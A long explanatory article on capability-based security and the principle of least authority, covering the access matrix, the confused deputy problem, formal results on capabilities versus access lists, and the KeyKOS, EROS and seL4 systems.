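# Capability-based security and the principle of least authority

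## What a capability is and what least authority asks for

Capability-based security is an approach to access control, the part of computer security that governs which users and programs can reach which files, devices and services. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. In a system built wholly on capabilities, a program that lacks the capability for a resource cannot even refer to it. Most everyday operating systems instead identify the user a program is running for and look that user up in a list of who may do what. Dennis and Van Horn proposed the capability design in 1966, and engineers have disagreed since then about which approach is the better foundation. The disagreement now extends to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through other software, often with their user's credentials.

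The principle of least authority usually accompanies capabilities. It requires each program to hold only the authority it needs for its task, which is harder to achieve than it sounds.

### The access matrix

Both designs record what each subject (the thing that acts, such as a user or a process) may do to each resource (the thing acted on, such as a file). Lampson's *Protection* (1971) gave the standard way to write this down, a table with a row for each subject, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions listed in each cell. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives a small example from a Unix machine, with three people and three files: the system's list of accounts, one user's own file, and the message shown at login.

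| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Lampson thought it impractical to store the whole table, because most of its cells are empty in practice. The table also grows quickly. A bank with 50,000 staff and 300 applications would need 15 million entries (Anderson 2020, *Security Engineering*, *Access Control* chapter). Designers therefore split the table, and there are two obvious ways to do so.

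Splitting the access matrix by column gives each resource a list of the subjects that may use it, called an access control list (ACL). The ACL for /u/markm/foo is "Alice: write; Carol: write". Splitting the matrix by row gives each subject a list of the resources it may use. Bob's list is "/etc/passwd: read; /etc/motd: read". Lampson called each pair of resource and rights in this list a capability, and the whole row a capability list, or C-list.

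Under ACLs, an administrator can find out who can write to a file by reading one list, but finding everything Bob can reach means searching every list on the machine. Anderson points out that in a large firm this can involve millions of files, and that a firm that dismisses an employee will usually cancel the password rather than search for the employee's entries. With C-lists, Bob's own list shows everything he can reach, but it may be hard to find everyone who has access to a particular file, which makes investigating an incident tedious.

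Miller and colleagues reject the conclusion that ACLs and C-lists are just two ways of filing the same information, because the table is a snapshot. It leaves out how the cells change and how a subject refers to a resource in the first place. An ACL contains the names of subjects, so its references run from the resource to the subject. Alice still needs a separate way to name the file she wants, such as a path, and the path gives her no right to anything. A C-list entry refers from the subject to the resource, so a single item can both pick out the file and authorise its use. Lampson's paper did include rules for changing cells. For example, the owner of a resource could add rights to anyone's row, but a subject could copy a right to another row only if the right carried a "copy flag". Miller and colleagues complain that teachers passed on the table without the rules.

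### Opening a file by name, and receiving it already open

Unix has had something very close to a capability for decades. When a program wants to read a file, it passes a path to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. The kernel checks the identity of the program's user against the file's permissions (its ACL). If the check succeeds, the kernel records the file and the kind of access in a table it keeps for that process, and returns the entry's position, a small integer called a file descriptor. The program then reads or writes by passing this integer to the kernel, which does not check the ACL again. If another process passes the same integer, the kernel looks it up in that process's own table and uses whatever entry is there, or returns an error. Lampson had already described this arrangement as a hybrid, in which one check against a list yields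 a capability that is used for every later access.

A Unix file descriptor carries the access right with it. Anderson counts descriptors as capabilities because they continue to grant access for some time after the file's permissions, or even its owner, have changed. Miller and colleagues call them nearly but not quite equivalent to object capabilities, which a program can pass on only along references it already holds. A Unix process can send an open descriptor to another process, but an ACL controls the socket it uses to do so.

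*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses two ordinary commands to show why the difference matters. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, copies one file to another. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, passes `cp` only the two file names, as strings, so `cp` has to open the files itself. Since the user could have typed any names, `cp` must be able to read and write every file that the user can.

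The second command, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, has the same effect, but the shell opens both files first, one for reading and one for writing, and starts `cat` with the two descriptors. `cat` needs only those descriptors, but on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with all of its user's authority. That authority is ambient, meaning that it takes effect through the user's identity without the program selecting it. In Miller and Shapiro's view, object-capability systems differ from familiar ones mostly by abolishing the first command's style, since familiar systems already support the second. Capsicum, a facility in the FreeBSD operating system, abolishes the first style for programs that opt in.

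Linux also uses the name "capabilities", taken from a draft of the POSIX standard, for a fixed set of flags that are not tied to particular resources. The flag CAP_CHOWN, for instance, lets a process change the ownership of any file on the machine. The discussion below does not refer to these flags.

### Least privilege, permission and authority

`cp` has far more power than copying one file requires. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the classic statement of the rule against such excess, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called it the principle of least privilege and compared it to the military rule of "need to know". They argued that under this rule an accident or error does less damage, privileged programs have fewer chances to interact in unintended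 ways, and there are fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed least privilege among eight design principles, which they offered more as warnings than as absolute rules. Another of the eight, complete mediation, requires a check on every access and scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. File descriptors fit this principle poorly, because an open descriptor is such a remembered result. Anyone who wants to build a whole system out of remembered results has to explain how an owner takes access back.

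Miller and Shapiro use the game Solitaire to illustrate the gap between the principle and practice. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save one file. On the widely used systems of 2003, it ran with all of its user's authority, so it could have searched the user's email and sold the contents without breaking any of the system's rules. Phones have since narrowed this gap. According to Anderson, Android treats apps from different companies as if they were different users and protects the data of each from the others.

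The word "privilege" conceals an ambiguity, however. A permission is a right to act on a resource directly, as the system records it. Authority is everything a subject can bring about, whether directly or through others that act on its requests. (Usage varies: *Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" for any ability to access a resource.)

Anderson's bookkeeping example shows how permission differs from authority. A firm wants every debit in its accounts to match a credit somewhere else, so it does not want Alice, a manager, to write to the accounting data as she pleases. It removes her access to the data and gives write permission to an accounts program, which she may run. The access matrix cell for Alice and the accounting data is now empty. Yet any software running as Alice can still change the data by starting the accounts program and submitting a transaction. The software therefore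 has the authority to cause a write, even though it has no permission to write to the data itself.

How much authority Alice's software has depends on the code of the accounts program. If the program accepts only balanced transactions, her software can make only balanced changes. If a bug lets the program write whatever it receives, her software can do as much harm as it could with full write permission, even though no cell of the table has changed.

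Least authority is therefore stricter than least permission. To check for least permission, an auditor can read a subject's row and strike out the rights it does not use. To check for least authority, the auditor must also examine every program the subject can call, what each does on request, and the programs they call in turn. A designer who removes a program's write permission but gives it access to a helper that will write anything has satisfied least permission without reducing the program's authority to write.

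Miller and Shapiro consider the difference between the two "enormous" and find it unclear which one Saltzer and Schroeder meant. The 1975 paper partly explains why. In it, Saltzer and Schroeder said they would concentrate on direct access, but they saw no conceptual reason to separate it from indirect access and called the separation perhaps the chief defect of their approach.

Helpers can also be useful. The accounts program lets the firm give Alice something between full write access and none, which the table has no entry for. Miller and Shapiro base their case on programs like this, whose behaviour limits what others can do. An analyst who works from the table alone must assume that every program will do as much harm as its access allows. That assumption is safe, but it makes some policies look impossible when a short, trustworthy helper could enforce them.

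Miller and Shapiro observe that as long as the `cp` command receives file names, the least authority it can work with is the user's entire authority over the file system. No administrator could restrict that authority further without breaking the command. Reducing it requires changing how the program receives its arguments, so least authority depends on the people who design software as well as those who configure it.

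### What makes a capability unforgeable

A capability protects nothing if a program can forge it. Designers have used three techniques to prevent forgery, and the choice of technique affects how capabilities can spread.

The first is a hardware tag. In the design that Saltzer and Schroeder describe under the title *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, every word of memory has an extra bit, which is on if the word is a capability and off if it is ordinary data or an instruction. The processor has special registers that determine which parts of memory a program can reach, and it loads them only from words whose bit is on. One instruction stores a special register in memory and turns the bit on. Every other instruction that writes to memory turns the bit off. A program can therefore copy its capabilities and keep them anywhere among its own data. If it tries to build a capability out of ordinary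 numbers or alter one it has, the write turns the bit off, and the word can't be used as a capability.

Lampson observed that most hardware lacked protected storage of this kind, but that the kernel could simulate it, though less conveniently, on any machine with memory protection. This second technique keeps the capabilities in memory that only the kernel can write and gives the program index numbers for them. Unix file descriptors work this way. A program can supply any integer, but the kernel looks it up in that program's own table, so an invented number can only reach capabilities the program already holds. Programs must go through the kernel to pass capabilities to each other, so the kernel can enforce rules about who passes what to whom.

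Neither technique helps much when the two programs run on different machines with different kernels. Designers then make the capability a number that is too hard to guess or forge. *Using Sparse Capabilities in a Distributed Operating System* (Tanenbaum, Mullender and van Renesse, 1986) describes Amoeba, a system spread over a network in which user programs manage the capabilities themselves and cryptography guards against tampering. An Amoeba capability is 128 bits long and, as Mullender explained in an online post, contains enough randomness to defeat guessing. A digital signature can also prevent forgery. In SPKI, a scheme for signed certificates, the certificate specifies a resource and a kind of access, and any alteration makes the signature invalid.

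The first two techniques make capabilities unforgeable if they are implemented correctly, while the third only makes a forgery very unlikely to succeed. The third also makes capabilities harder to contain, because a number can go wherever data can go. A program that can send text can include an Amoeba capability in that text without the kernel detecting the transfer. With tags or kernel tables, a system can treat sending data and sending a capability as separate operations, and allow one while forbidding the other. Miller and colleagues attribute the long-standing belief that capabilities cannot be contained partly to critics who assumed that every capability is just a string of bits.

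### Three positions

Miller and Shapiro want every access to go through a capability and no program to start with its user's whole authority. Advocates of central policy would have an administrator or a government set rules that neither users nor programs can override. Saltzer and Schroeder stopped short of that, but recommended limiting freely copied capabilities to the lowest layer of a system, with something like an ACL above to keep control of every grant. A third camp would add capabilities to the systems people already run, and Anderson reports that recent versions of Windows, FreeBSD and iOS have begun to do so. The three camps disagree about whether an owner can withdraw a capability that others have copied, find out who holds it, or stop it from spreading. They also disagree about how much it helps to join the name of a resource to the right to use it, which is supposed to prevent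 the confused deputy, a program led to use one party's authority for another party's purpose. Finally, they disagree about whether the gain would justify rewriting so much software. Under any of the three approaches, somebody still has to work out how little authority a task needs, and Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro argue in *The Structure of Authority* (2005) that people who treat security as a separate concern are in no position to know.

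## Ambient authority, the confused deputy and the case for capabilities

Much of the case for object capabilities rests on an accident in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) called his account of it, *The Confused Deputy*, "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. He already knew about capabilities and thought them neat, but the accident convinced him they were necessary.

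### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did. Users could run a compiler stored in a directory named SYSX and give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. To give the compiler permission to write there, the team granted it a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

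SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had the home files license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

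An obvious remedy is for the compiler to check the name it receives, but Hardy found a problem with each possible check. Refusing every file outside the user's own directory would stop people from sending output elsewhere, which they had good reasons to do. Refusing files in SYSX would block someone with proper access who might want output there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Names are also hard to check correctly. *String processing errors* (Karp, 2026) repeats the example of a program that should open only files under /data. The name /data/../etc/passwd begins with /data, but ".." means "go up one directory", so the operating system opens /etc/passwd.

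Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when his team added the license. To discover this, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote to a file. Changing the operating system's rules didn't solve the problem, because each new clause that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. As late as 2019, Miller wrote in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, a mailing-list discussion, that he knew of no automated system for spotting vulnerabilities like the compiler's.

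Hardy saw the compiler as a deputy with two masters. It had authority from the user who ran it and from its license, and it could not indicate to the operating system which one a request relied on. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", so that the compiler could try to open the debugging file with only the user's authority. A request for BILL would then fail. But some applications needed more than two hats, the system had kinds of authority besides file access, and the changes spread through the system.

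Tymshare could also have used an access control list that let the compiler write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX. This would have protected BILL, but a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. The compiler must be able to write to STAT, so narrowing its permissions further would not help. Miller and colleagues tell a simplified version in which the compiler's job includes writing to BILL itself, so narrower permissions would not protect the billing records either.

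With capabilities, whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability to STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the user's, without handling any file names. A user can make the compiler overwrite BILL only by passing it a capability to BILL, and anyone who has that capability could overwrite the file without the compiler. A University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, adapts this to Unix. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file descriptor under an agreed number, such as 3. The shell does the same for `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`.

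Hardy reported that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, because capabilities replaced several separate mechanisms for naming and protection. He had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage. He gave no measurements, and he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS. He also thought that systems combining capabilities with traditional mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the drawbacks of both than they gained.

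### Ambient authority and forged web requests

Both of the compiler's authorities were ambient, since it used them without selecting either. Miller and colleagues compare ambient authority to a building whose doors have no keys and open for the right people. This is convenient for a program that acts for one party, but a program that acts for two cannot specify whose authority to use.

Web browsers have the same fault. When a user logs in to a bank's website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to that site. If the user then visits a page written by an attacker, the page can instruct the browser to send the bank a payment request. If the browser attaches the cookie and the bank relies on it alone, the bank will treat the request as the user's own. This is cross-site request forgery, in which the attacker interferes with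 the user's session by "injecting network requests via the user's browser" (Barth, 2010). The browser takes the place of Hardy's compiler, using the user's authority to carry out a request the attacker chose. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues) likewise blames ambient authority for turning browsers into confused deputies.

Many sites defend themselves by placing a secret random value in their own forms and rejecting requests that lack it. The attacker's page cannot read the value and so cannot supply it. The secret resembles a capability in that a request must present it explicitly.

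*ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009) goes further and argues that access lists cannot make correct decisions once more than two parties interact, because the information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass between them. Close made the same argument in a debate over a web standard for messages between sites, in which the receiving site decides what to allow by checking where a request came from. Suppose a printing site asks a photo site to save an album at an address in a storage account that only the photo site may use. The storage service accepts the request because it comes from the photo site, even though the printing site supplied the address. Close proposed using web-keys instead, which are web addresses that carry the right to use whatever they name. The printing site could then supply only an address that it could use itself.

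Other advocates of capabilities make a weaker claim. Karp wrote in 2025 that he had worked through about ten such hazards and that access lists could handle them, but with much more complexity. Tymshare's hat-switching call and the secret values in web forms support this weaker claim. Both repairs work, but each covers only one kind of request, and programmers have to remember to use it.

### Four models and seven properties

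Miller and colleagues think people misjudge capabilities partly because the word covers several designs, and they compare four models. Two of them, access lists as columns and capabilities as rows, are the two ways of splitting the access matrix. In the capabilities-as-keys model, a capability is like a door key that its holder can copy and give to anyone. In the object-capability model, a capability is a reference to an object, and a subject can pass it only to another subject it already holds a reference to. The table gives their verdict on each model, where "open" means the model does not settle the question.

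| Property | Lists as columns | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Naming a resource always conveys the authority to use it | impossible | open | no | yes |
| B. Subjects can create new subjects | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
| C. Each subject manages its own authorities | not in practice | in practice | yes | yes |
| D. A subject must select the authority it uses | no | no | yes | yes |
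| E. Resources can also be subjects | open | open | no | yes |
| F. Passing authority requires existing access to the recipient | open | open | no | yes |
| G. New resources can come under control as they appear | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Properties A and D are relevant to confused deputies. Property D rules out ambient authority, so a deputy can keep its masters' authorities apart. Property A goes further and requires whoever names a resource to supply the authority to use it. Property A implies D because every request must name a resource, and if the name carries the authority, choosing the name also chooses the authority.

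The key model has D without A, since a person can point at a door without having its key. A compiler could safely hold one key to BILL for billing and accept another from the user for debugging output, as long as it used each for its own purpose. If it tried every key on its ring until one opened the door the user had named, it would repeat Hardy's accident. This problem still matters for systems that express capabilities as signed certificates. Karp (2026), in *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities*, does not object to systems in which a request identifies the certificate itself, for instance by a hash of its contents, but distinguishes them from systems in which the request gives the resource's name as a separate string.

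Miller and colleagues consider properties B and G necessary for least privilege but not sufficient. Property B lets a user start a program with only part of the user's authority, because each running copy is a separate subject. Access lists make this difficult because they name subjects, and someone has to update those names as processes start and end. Designers therefore usually list user accounts instead of processes. Property G lets a system control access to individual files as programs create them, which a scheme with a fixed set of privileges cannot do.

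Property C concerns who can change access. Anyone who can edit one entry in a file's access list can generally edit the whole list. Under property C, a program can give a helper one of its own rights without gaining control over everyone else's access to the file.

Property E lets a program stand in for a resource. Alice can give Bob a reference to a small program of hers that forwards his requests to a file, and Bob can use it as if it were the file. Miller and colleagues base revocation on this property and confinement on property F, though advocates of central policy dispute how much these mechanisms achieve.

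### Are access lists and capabilities equivalent?

These properties let Miller and colleagues specify what the access matrix leaves out. Two systems with identical matrices may differ in who can create a subject or pass on a right, and in whether naming a file conveys the right to use it. Hardy's compiler went wrong on this last point. They report that David Wagner, a security researcher, believed access lists and capabilities were roughly equivalent until one of the group persuaded him otherwise, and that he agreed to go on record saying so.

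Whether access lists and capabilities are equivalent depends on the model of capabilities. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) note in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* that Chander, Dean and Mitchell had proved the two equivalent, but in a model that treated capabilities as rows of an access matrix and lacked Property A. Rajani and colleagues examined what happens when Property A holds.

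They designed a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and code may write only to locations whose owner ranks at or below the code's level. They then gave the language two sets of rules, both of which prevent unauthorised writes. The access-control rules check the code's rank when it writes. The capability rules stop code from obtaining a write reference that it has no right to use. The access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, and some that they don't. For example, under access control, code may store a reference to a location that it cannot write to, much as anyone may write down the path of a forbidden file. Under the capability rules, the program stops when it tries to obtain that reference.

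The proof confirms that the two designs differ when they enforce the same policy, but its capability rules are unusual. They compare every value that code computes with a central policy, which Rajani and colleagues liken to the filter that the Firefox browser places between websites. Most object-capability systems have no such policy, and a subject's authority is whatever its references let it do. Rajani and colleagues also point out that Miller's group called only Property A impossible for access lists, and they see no theoretical reason why an access-list system could not have Properties B to G. Redesigning access lists therefore cannot remove the separation between naming a resource and having the right to use it.

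### The attacks that capabilities do not stop

In late 2009, Miller wrote that he knew of no paper that answered the capability community's analysis of the confused deputy. Rajani and colleagues later tested that analysis by defining exactly when a program is free of such attacks. They believed their definition was the first, although Miller had earlier credited Spiessens's *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (2007) with formalising the problem.

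Their definition starts with a program E that has a gap where an attacker can insert code. E[c] is the program with the attacker's code c in the gap. The attacker wants to change certain memory locations. E is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every c that lets E[c] finish and every such location r, at least one of these conditions holds:

- **No control.** Whatever other code the attacker inserts, r ends with the same value whenever the program finishes.
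- **Direct write.** Some code running with the attacker's authority alone could have put that final value in r.

A confused deputy attack requires an attacker who can affect the location but could not have written the value there directly.

This definition is too strict for ordinary services. A user of a paid compiler legitimately affects the billing file, because a longer program may cost more to compile. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark part of a program as "endorsed", meaning that it intentionally acts on another party's behalf, and they exempt that part from the test.

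They then tried four kinds of attack. In the table, "copy tracking" and "full tracking" are two ways of following where data came from.

| What the attacker controls | Access control | Capabilities | Copy tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes to | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| The value the deputy writes | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
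| A condition that decides what the deputy writes | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
| The value written through a capability already left in the attacker's memory | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |

Capabilities stop Hardy's attack, in which the attacker chooses the location. The attacker would need a reference to the billing file to pass to the deputy, and the capability rules prevent the attacker from obtaining one.

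In the other three attacks, the deputy does not need a reference from the attacker. Rajani and colleagues compare the second to SQL injection, in which an attacker corrupts a web server's database by sending text to the server. The server is supposed to write to the database and has a valid capability for it, but the attacker controls what it writes. In the third attack, the deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker has set. The fourth depends on a mistake made before the program starts, which leaves the attacker's memory holding a capability to a protected location. The attacker cannot use this capability, but the deputy uses it to write the attacker's value. AI agents that read strangers' text while holding their users' credentials face the same kinds of influence.

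Capabilities do suffice under two restrictions. Outside the endorsed parts, no code with authority beyond the attacker's may contain a write capability to a location that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to, and the memory must not contain such a capability at the start. The deputy then has no way to obtain one, so those locations never change. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions make their language useless for almost all practical purposes. A deputy is usually useful because it can do things that its clients cannot. Hardy's compiler, for example, has to write to a statistics file that its users cannot write to, and the restrictions would deny it the capability unless the programmer endorsed that step.

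The system can relax the restrictions by tracking where data comes from. It labels every value with a rank no higher than that of its lowest-ranked source. Before each write outside an endorsed part, it compares the label with the rank of the location's owner and refuses the write if the data ranks too low. This prevents the corruption of the database, because the text came from the attacker. It also stops the fourth attack, because the deputy took the capability from the attacker's memory and the label records this.

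Copy tracking misses the third attack because the deputy's own code contains the numbers 41 and 42, and the attacker only determines which one it writes. Full tracking also records the origin of each condition and attaches that origin to everything the program writes while the condition determines which code runs. Rajani and colleagues prove that this stops every confused-deputy attack in their language, except in the endorsed parts.

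Full tracking takes considerably more work at run time than copy tracking, and both reject some harmless programs. Copy tracking will halt a program that copies data from a lower-ranking location to a higher-ranking one even when no attacker is present, while the capability rules let it run. For example, an online shop has to store customers' text in its order database. Tracking can detect that the text reached the database but can't determine whether it should, so the programmer would have to decide that and endorse the step, and the guarantee would no longer cover it.

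These results refute the claim that capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack, but Miller and colleagues made a narrower claim in 2003. They wrote that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion but does not guarantee it, and that joining names to authority rules out attacks in which someone designates a resource they should not reach. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a confused deputy. *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026), from a July mailing-list discussion, defines the term as a program that uses its own permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. By that definition, the web server that writes an attacker's text to the correct database is not a confused deputy, although the damage may be just as bad.

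Even on Karp's narrower definition, a programmer can build a confused deputy in a capability system. William Leslie, another participant in the discussion, noted that the programmer need only store the deputy's capabilities in a table and let clients choose one by its label. A client can then name a resource without having any right to it, as Hardy's user did. Miller replied that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate resources, but he called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies would not meet. His rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids rights amplification, which means combining capabilities to obtain authority that none of them gives separately.

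## Least authority in the operating systems KeyKOS, EROS and seL4

When the compiler overwrote Tymshare's billing records, the company was already building an operating system in which every access went through a capability. It had started work in 1975 because it wanted to sell time on one machine to customers who distrusted each other, bill them accurately and keep the service running around the clock. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues report in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that the system, later named KeyKOS, began production work on an IBM mainframe in January 1983.

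### Domains, keys and messages in KeyKOS

KeyKOS stores data separately from capabilities, which it calls keys. Each page holds 4,096 bytes of data, and each node holds sixteen keys. Only the kernel can access the bits of a key. Keys behave like object capabilities.

In KeyKOS, each program runs in a domain, which is roughly a process together with everything it may use. Hardy's *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985) describes a domain as having sixteen slots for the keys its program can use and some special slots, one of which determines its memory. The program refers to a key by its slot number. A domain created by a directory's owner does not automatically get access to that directory, and it cannot write to a terminal unless it holds a key to one. A program like `cp`, which is written to open any file its user can name, could not open files that way.

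A program acts by invoking a key, which sends a message to the object the key designates. The message contains up to four keys, up to 4,096 bytes of data, and a number that usually selects an operation. The sender can include only keys it holds, and the recipient can keep copies of the ones it receives.

Suppose a program uses a sorting service to sort a table. It invokes its key to the service with the CALL operation and includes a key to the table in the message. The kernel suspends the caller and adds a resume key to the message. When the service finishes, it invokes the resume key, which delivers the answer and wakes the caller. The kernel then cancels every copy of the resume key, so the caller receives only one answer even if the service passes the job and the resume key to another domain.

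The service does not inherit its caller's authority and cannot tell who called. If it needs to distinguish its clients, it can give them keys that carry different 8-bit numbers, and the kernel delivers the number with each message. The service can keep using its copy of the key to the table after it has replied. To prevent this, a caller can pass it a key to an intermediate object that forwards requests to the table, and destroy that object afterwards. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues recommend this method of revocation in *Security in KeyKOS*, but warn that it can fail if the two sides can exchange keys through the intermediate object, because they may then establish a direct connection.

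### Storage, processor time and persistence

Programs in KeyKOS also need keys to use storage and processor time. A program obtains pages and nodes from a space bank, an object that records which ones are in use and can limit how many a client takes. A department that has paid for a megabyte receives a key to a bank with 256 pages, which it can divide among smaller banks. When a program returns a page, the kernel cancels all the keys to it, so a former user cannot read the next owner's data. The holder of a bank can also make a single request to reclaim everything obtained from it.

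Meters do the same for processor time. A domain can run only if it has a key to a meter with time left. Meters form a tree, and the time a domain uses counts against its own meter and every meter above it. When a meter reaches zero, the domain stops without losing its data, and a program called the meter keeper can add more time.

Keys also survive a shutdown. On Unix, file descriptors disappear when the machine stops, so programs must reopen their files by name. The KeyKOS kernel saves the whole state of the system to disk every few minutes, including running programs and the keys they hold. After a power failure, it restores the latest saved state, and programs continue with the authority they had. Key Logic staff demonstrated this at a trade show in 1990 by unplugging a machine on request. It was running again, with its windows intact, within 30 seconds of the power returning. A crash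 could still lose a few minutes' work, so databases could ask the kernel to save particular pages immediately.

KeyKOS ran older software by imitating the operating systems that software was written for. In its version of Unix, each process had a separate copy of the code that handled Unix requests, so a crash in one copy did not affect the others. Bomberger and colleagues compared this version with Mach 2.5, another Unix system, and found that the KeyKOS version created and ended processes about six times faster but was nearly four times slower at opening and closing files. File operations were slower because the developers had made every file's record a separate domain, and the messages between domains took more time than the simpler code saved. The comparison was limited and was made by the system's own developers, but it shows that dividing a system into ever smaller parts can slow it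 down.

### The factory

A customer may want to run a stranger's tax program on private accounts. The customer fears that the program will send the accounts to its author, and the author fears that the customer will copy the program. Ordinary capabilities do not resolve this, because one of them must give the other a key to something valuable. In Hardy's *Computer security system* (1986), a patent, the solution is the factory, a trusted object that produces domains of one kind. It works as follows:

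1. The author installs the tax program in a new factory, along with any keys that the program will need.
2. The author seals the factory and thereby loses the keys that could change its contents.
3. The author gives the customer a key to the sealed factory.
4. The customer passes that key to a factory of their own, which inspects the keys installed in the author's factory. It accepts keys that it knows to be harmless and "sensory" keys, which only allow reading. Any other key that leads outside is a "hole", and the author's factory fails the check unless the customer has agreed to that hole.
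5. If the check succeeds, the customer asks the author's factory for a new domain and supplies the storage from the customer's own space bank.
6. The customer sends the accounts to the new domain and receives the result.

The check examines the program's keys, not its code. If the author has installed a key to their own space bank so that the program can store a copy of the accounts there, the customer's factory finds the key and refuses to certify the program. Without that key, the program may still contain instructions for copying the accounts, but it has nowhere outside the customer's control to put the copy. The check can find every key because keys are kept only in nodes and cannot be hidden among data.

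The holder of an ordinary read-only key to a node cannot change the node but can take out a key stored there, which may let the holder write to something else. A sensory key prevents this by weakening every key obtained through it, so its holder can read an entire structure but cannot alter any of it or send a message out through it.

The factory also protects the author. The customer can send messages to the new domain but cannot read its code, and modifying it requires the consent of both parties. In 1986, both had to trust a kernel of 25,000 lines and another 25,000 lines of system code, which included the code for creating factories.

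Information could still leak through timing. For example, a program might read a shared page so that the kernel loads it into memory, and an accomplice could detect this by measuring how long its own read of the page takes. Rajunas and colleagues accepted that this was possible in theory, though they expected other activity on the machine to obscure the signal. They thought giving programs a simulated clock would close these channels, but IBM had built the necessary hardware change only as an experiment.

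### EROS

Jonathan Shapiro led the development of EROS, which began in 1991 as a reconstruction of KeyKOS from its published documentation. EROS kept the rule that programs can name and use resources only through capabilities, and like KeyKOS, it saved running programs together with their authority. It also kept the factory, under the name "constructor".

The main change was the hardware. EROS ran on ordinary PC processors, which were slow to switch between a program and the kernel, and a system made of many small processes switches constantly. Shapiro therefore concentrated on making messages fast. By 1999, EROS on a Pentium processor was competitive with the L4 family of kernels, which were known for fast messages. His group also produced a formal proof about the constructor's confinement and used EROS to build a window system and network software from small components. In 2003, he described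 weaknesses in systems, including EROS and L4, that make the sender of a message wait for the recipient. EROS remained a research system, and its developers stopped work on it in 2005.

### How seL4 creates, shares and revokes capabilities

seL4, a later member of the L4 family, has a much smaller kernel than Linux. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts it at about 10,000 lines of code, against 20 million for Linux. Files, networking and device drivers are the work of ordinary programs, each confined to its own memory. seL4 does not save running programs as KeyKOS did, so a startup program has to distribute capabilities each time the machine starts.

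An seL4 program's capabilities are in its capability space, which consists of one or more tables called CNodes. The program refers to a capability by its position, as with a Unix file descriptor, and the kernel checks that the capability permits the requested operation. seL4 has ten types of object, including frames (pieces of memory), threads, CNodes and endpoints (which programs use to call each other).

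When the machine starts, the first program receives capabilities to all the memory that the kernel does not need for itself. This memory is "untyped", which means it has no assigned use. To create an object such as an endpoint, a program invokes the retype operation on a capability to untyped memory. The kernel turns part of that memory into the endpoint and places a capability for it in the program's capability space. A program that has no untyped memory cannot create objects, so it cannot exhaust memory that belongs to others. The kernel also prevents objects from overlapping in memory, because if a frame overlapped a CNode, a program could forge capabilities by writing to the frame.

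A program can share one of its capabilities by "minting" a copy with fewer rights. Suppose Alice has created a frame and wants Bob to read it. She mints a read-only capability and sends it to Bob through an endpoint. She can do this only if her capability to the endpoint includes the right to pass other capabilities. A designer can withhold that right to let two programs exchange data but not authority.

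The kernel keeps a capability derivation tree, which records where capabilities came from. Bob's read-only capability is below Alice's original in the tree. If Bob gives Carol a copy, her capability also goes below Alice's original. Deleting only Bob's capability would leave Carol's working, but if Alice revokes through her original, the kernel deletes every capability below it, wherever the copies are. Capabilities to new objects go below the capability to the untyped memory that the objects came from, so revoking through that capability destroys all the objects and makes the memory available again. Revocation can take a long time, so the kernel works in short steps and can pause between them to respond to hardware.

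Recent versions of seL4 also control processor time with capabilities, much as KeyKOS did with meters. A scheduling context gives a thread a budget of processor time for each period. In one of Heiser's examples, a vehicle's network driver may use 3 microseconds in every 10. The driver can respond quickly to the network but can never take more than 30% of the processor, even if it has a higher priority than the vehicle's control software.

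### A driver, a parser and a store

A device that extracts text from files it receives over a network might have a driver for the network card, a parser that interprets the files, and a store that keeps the extracted records in memory. The parser is the most exposed to attack because strangers choose its input.

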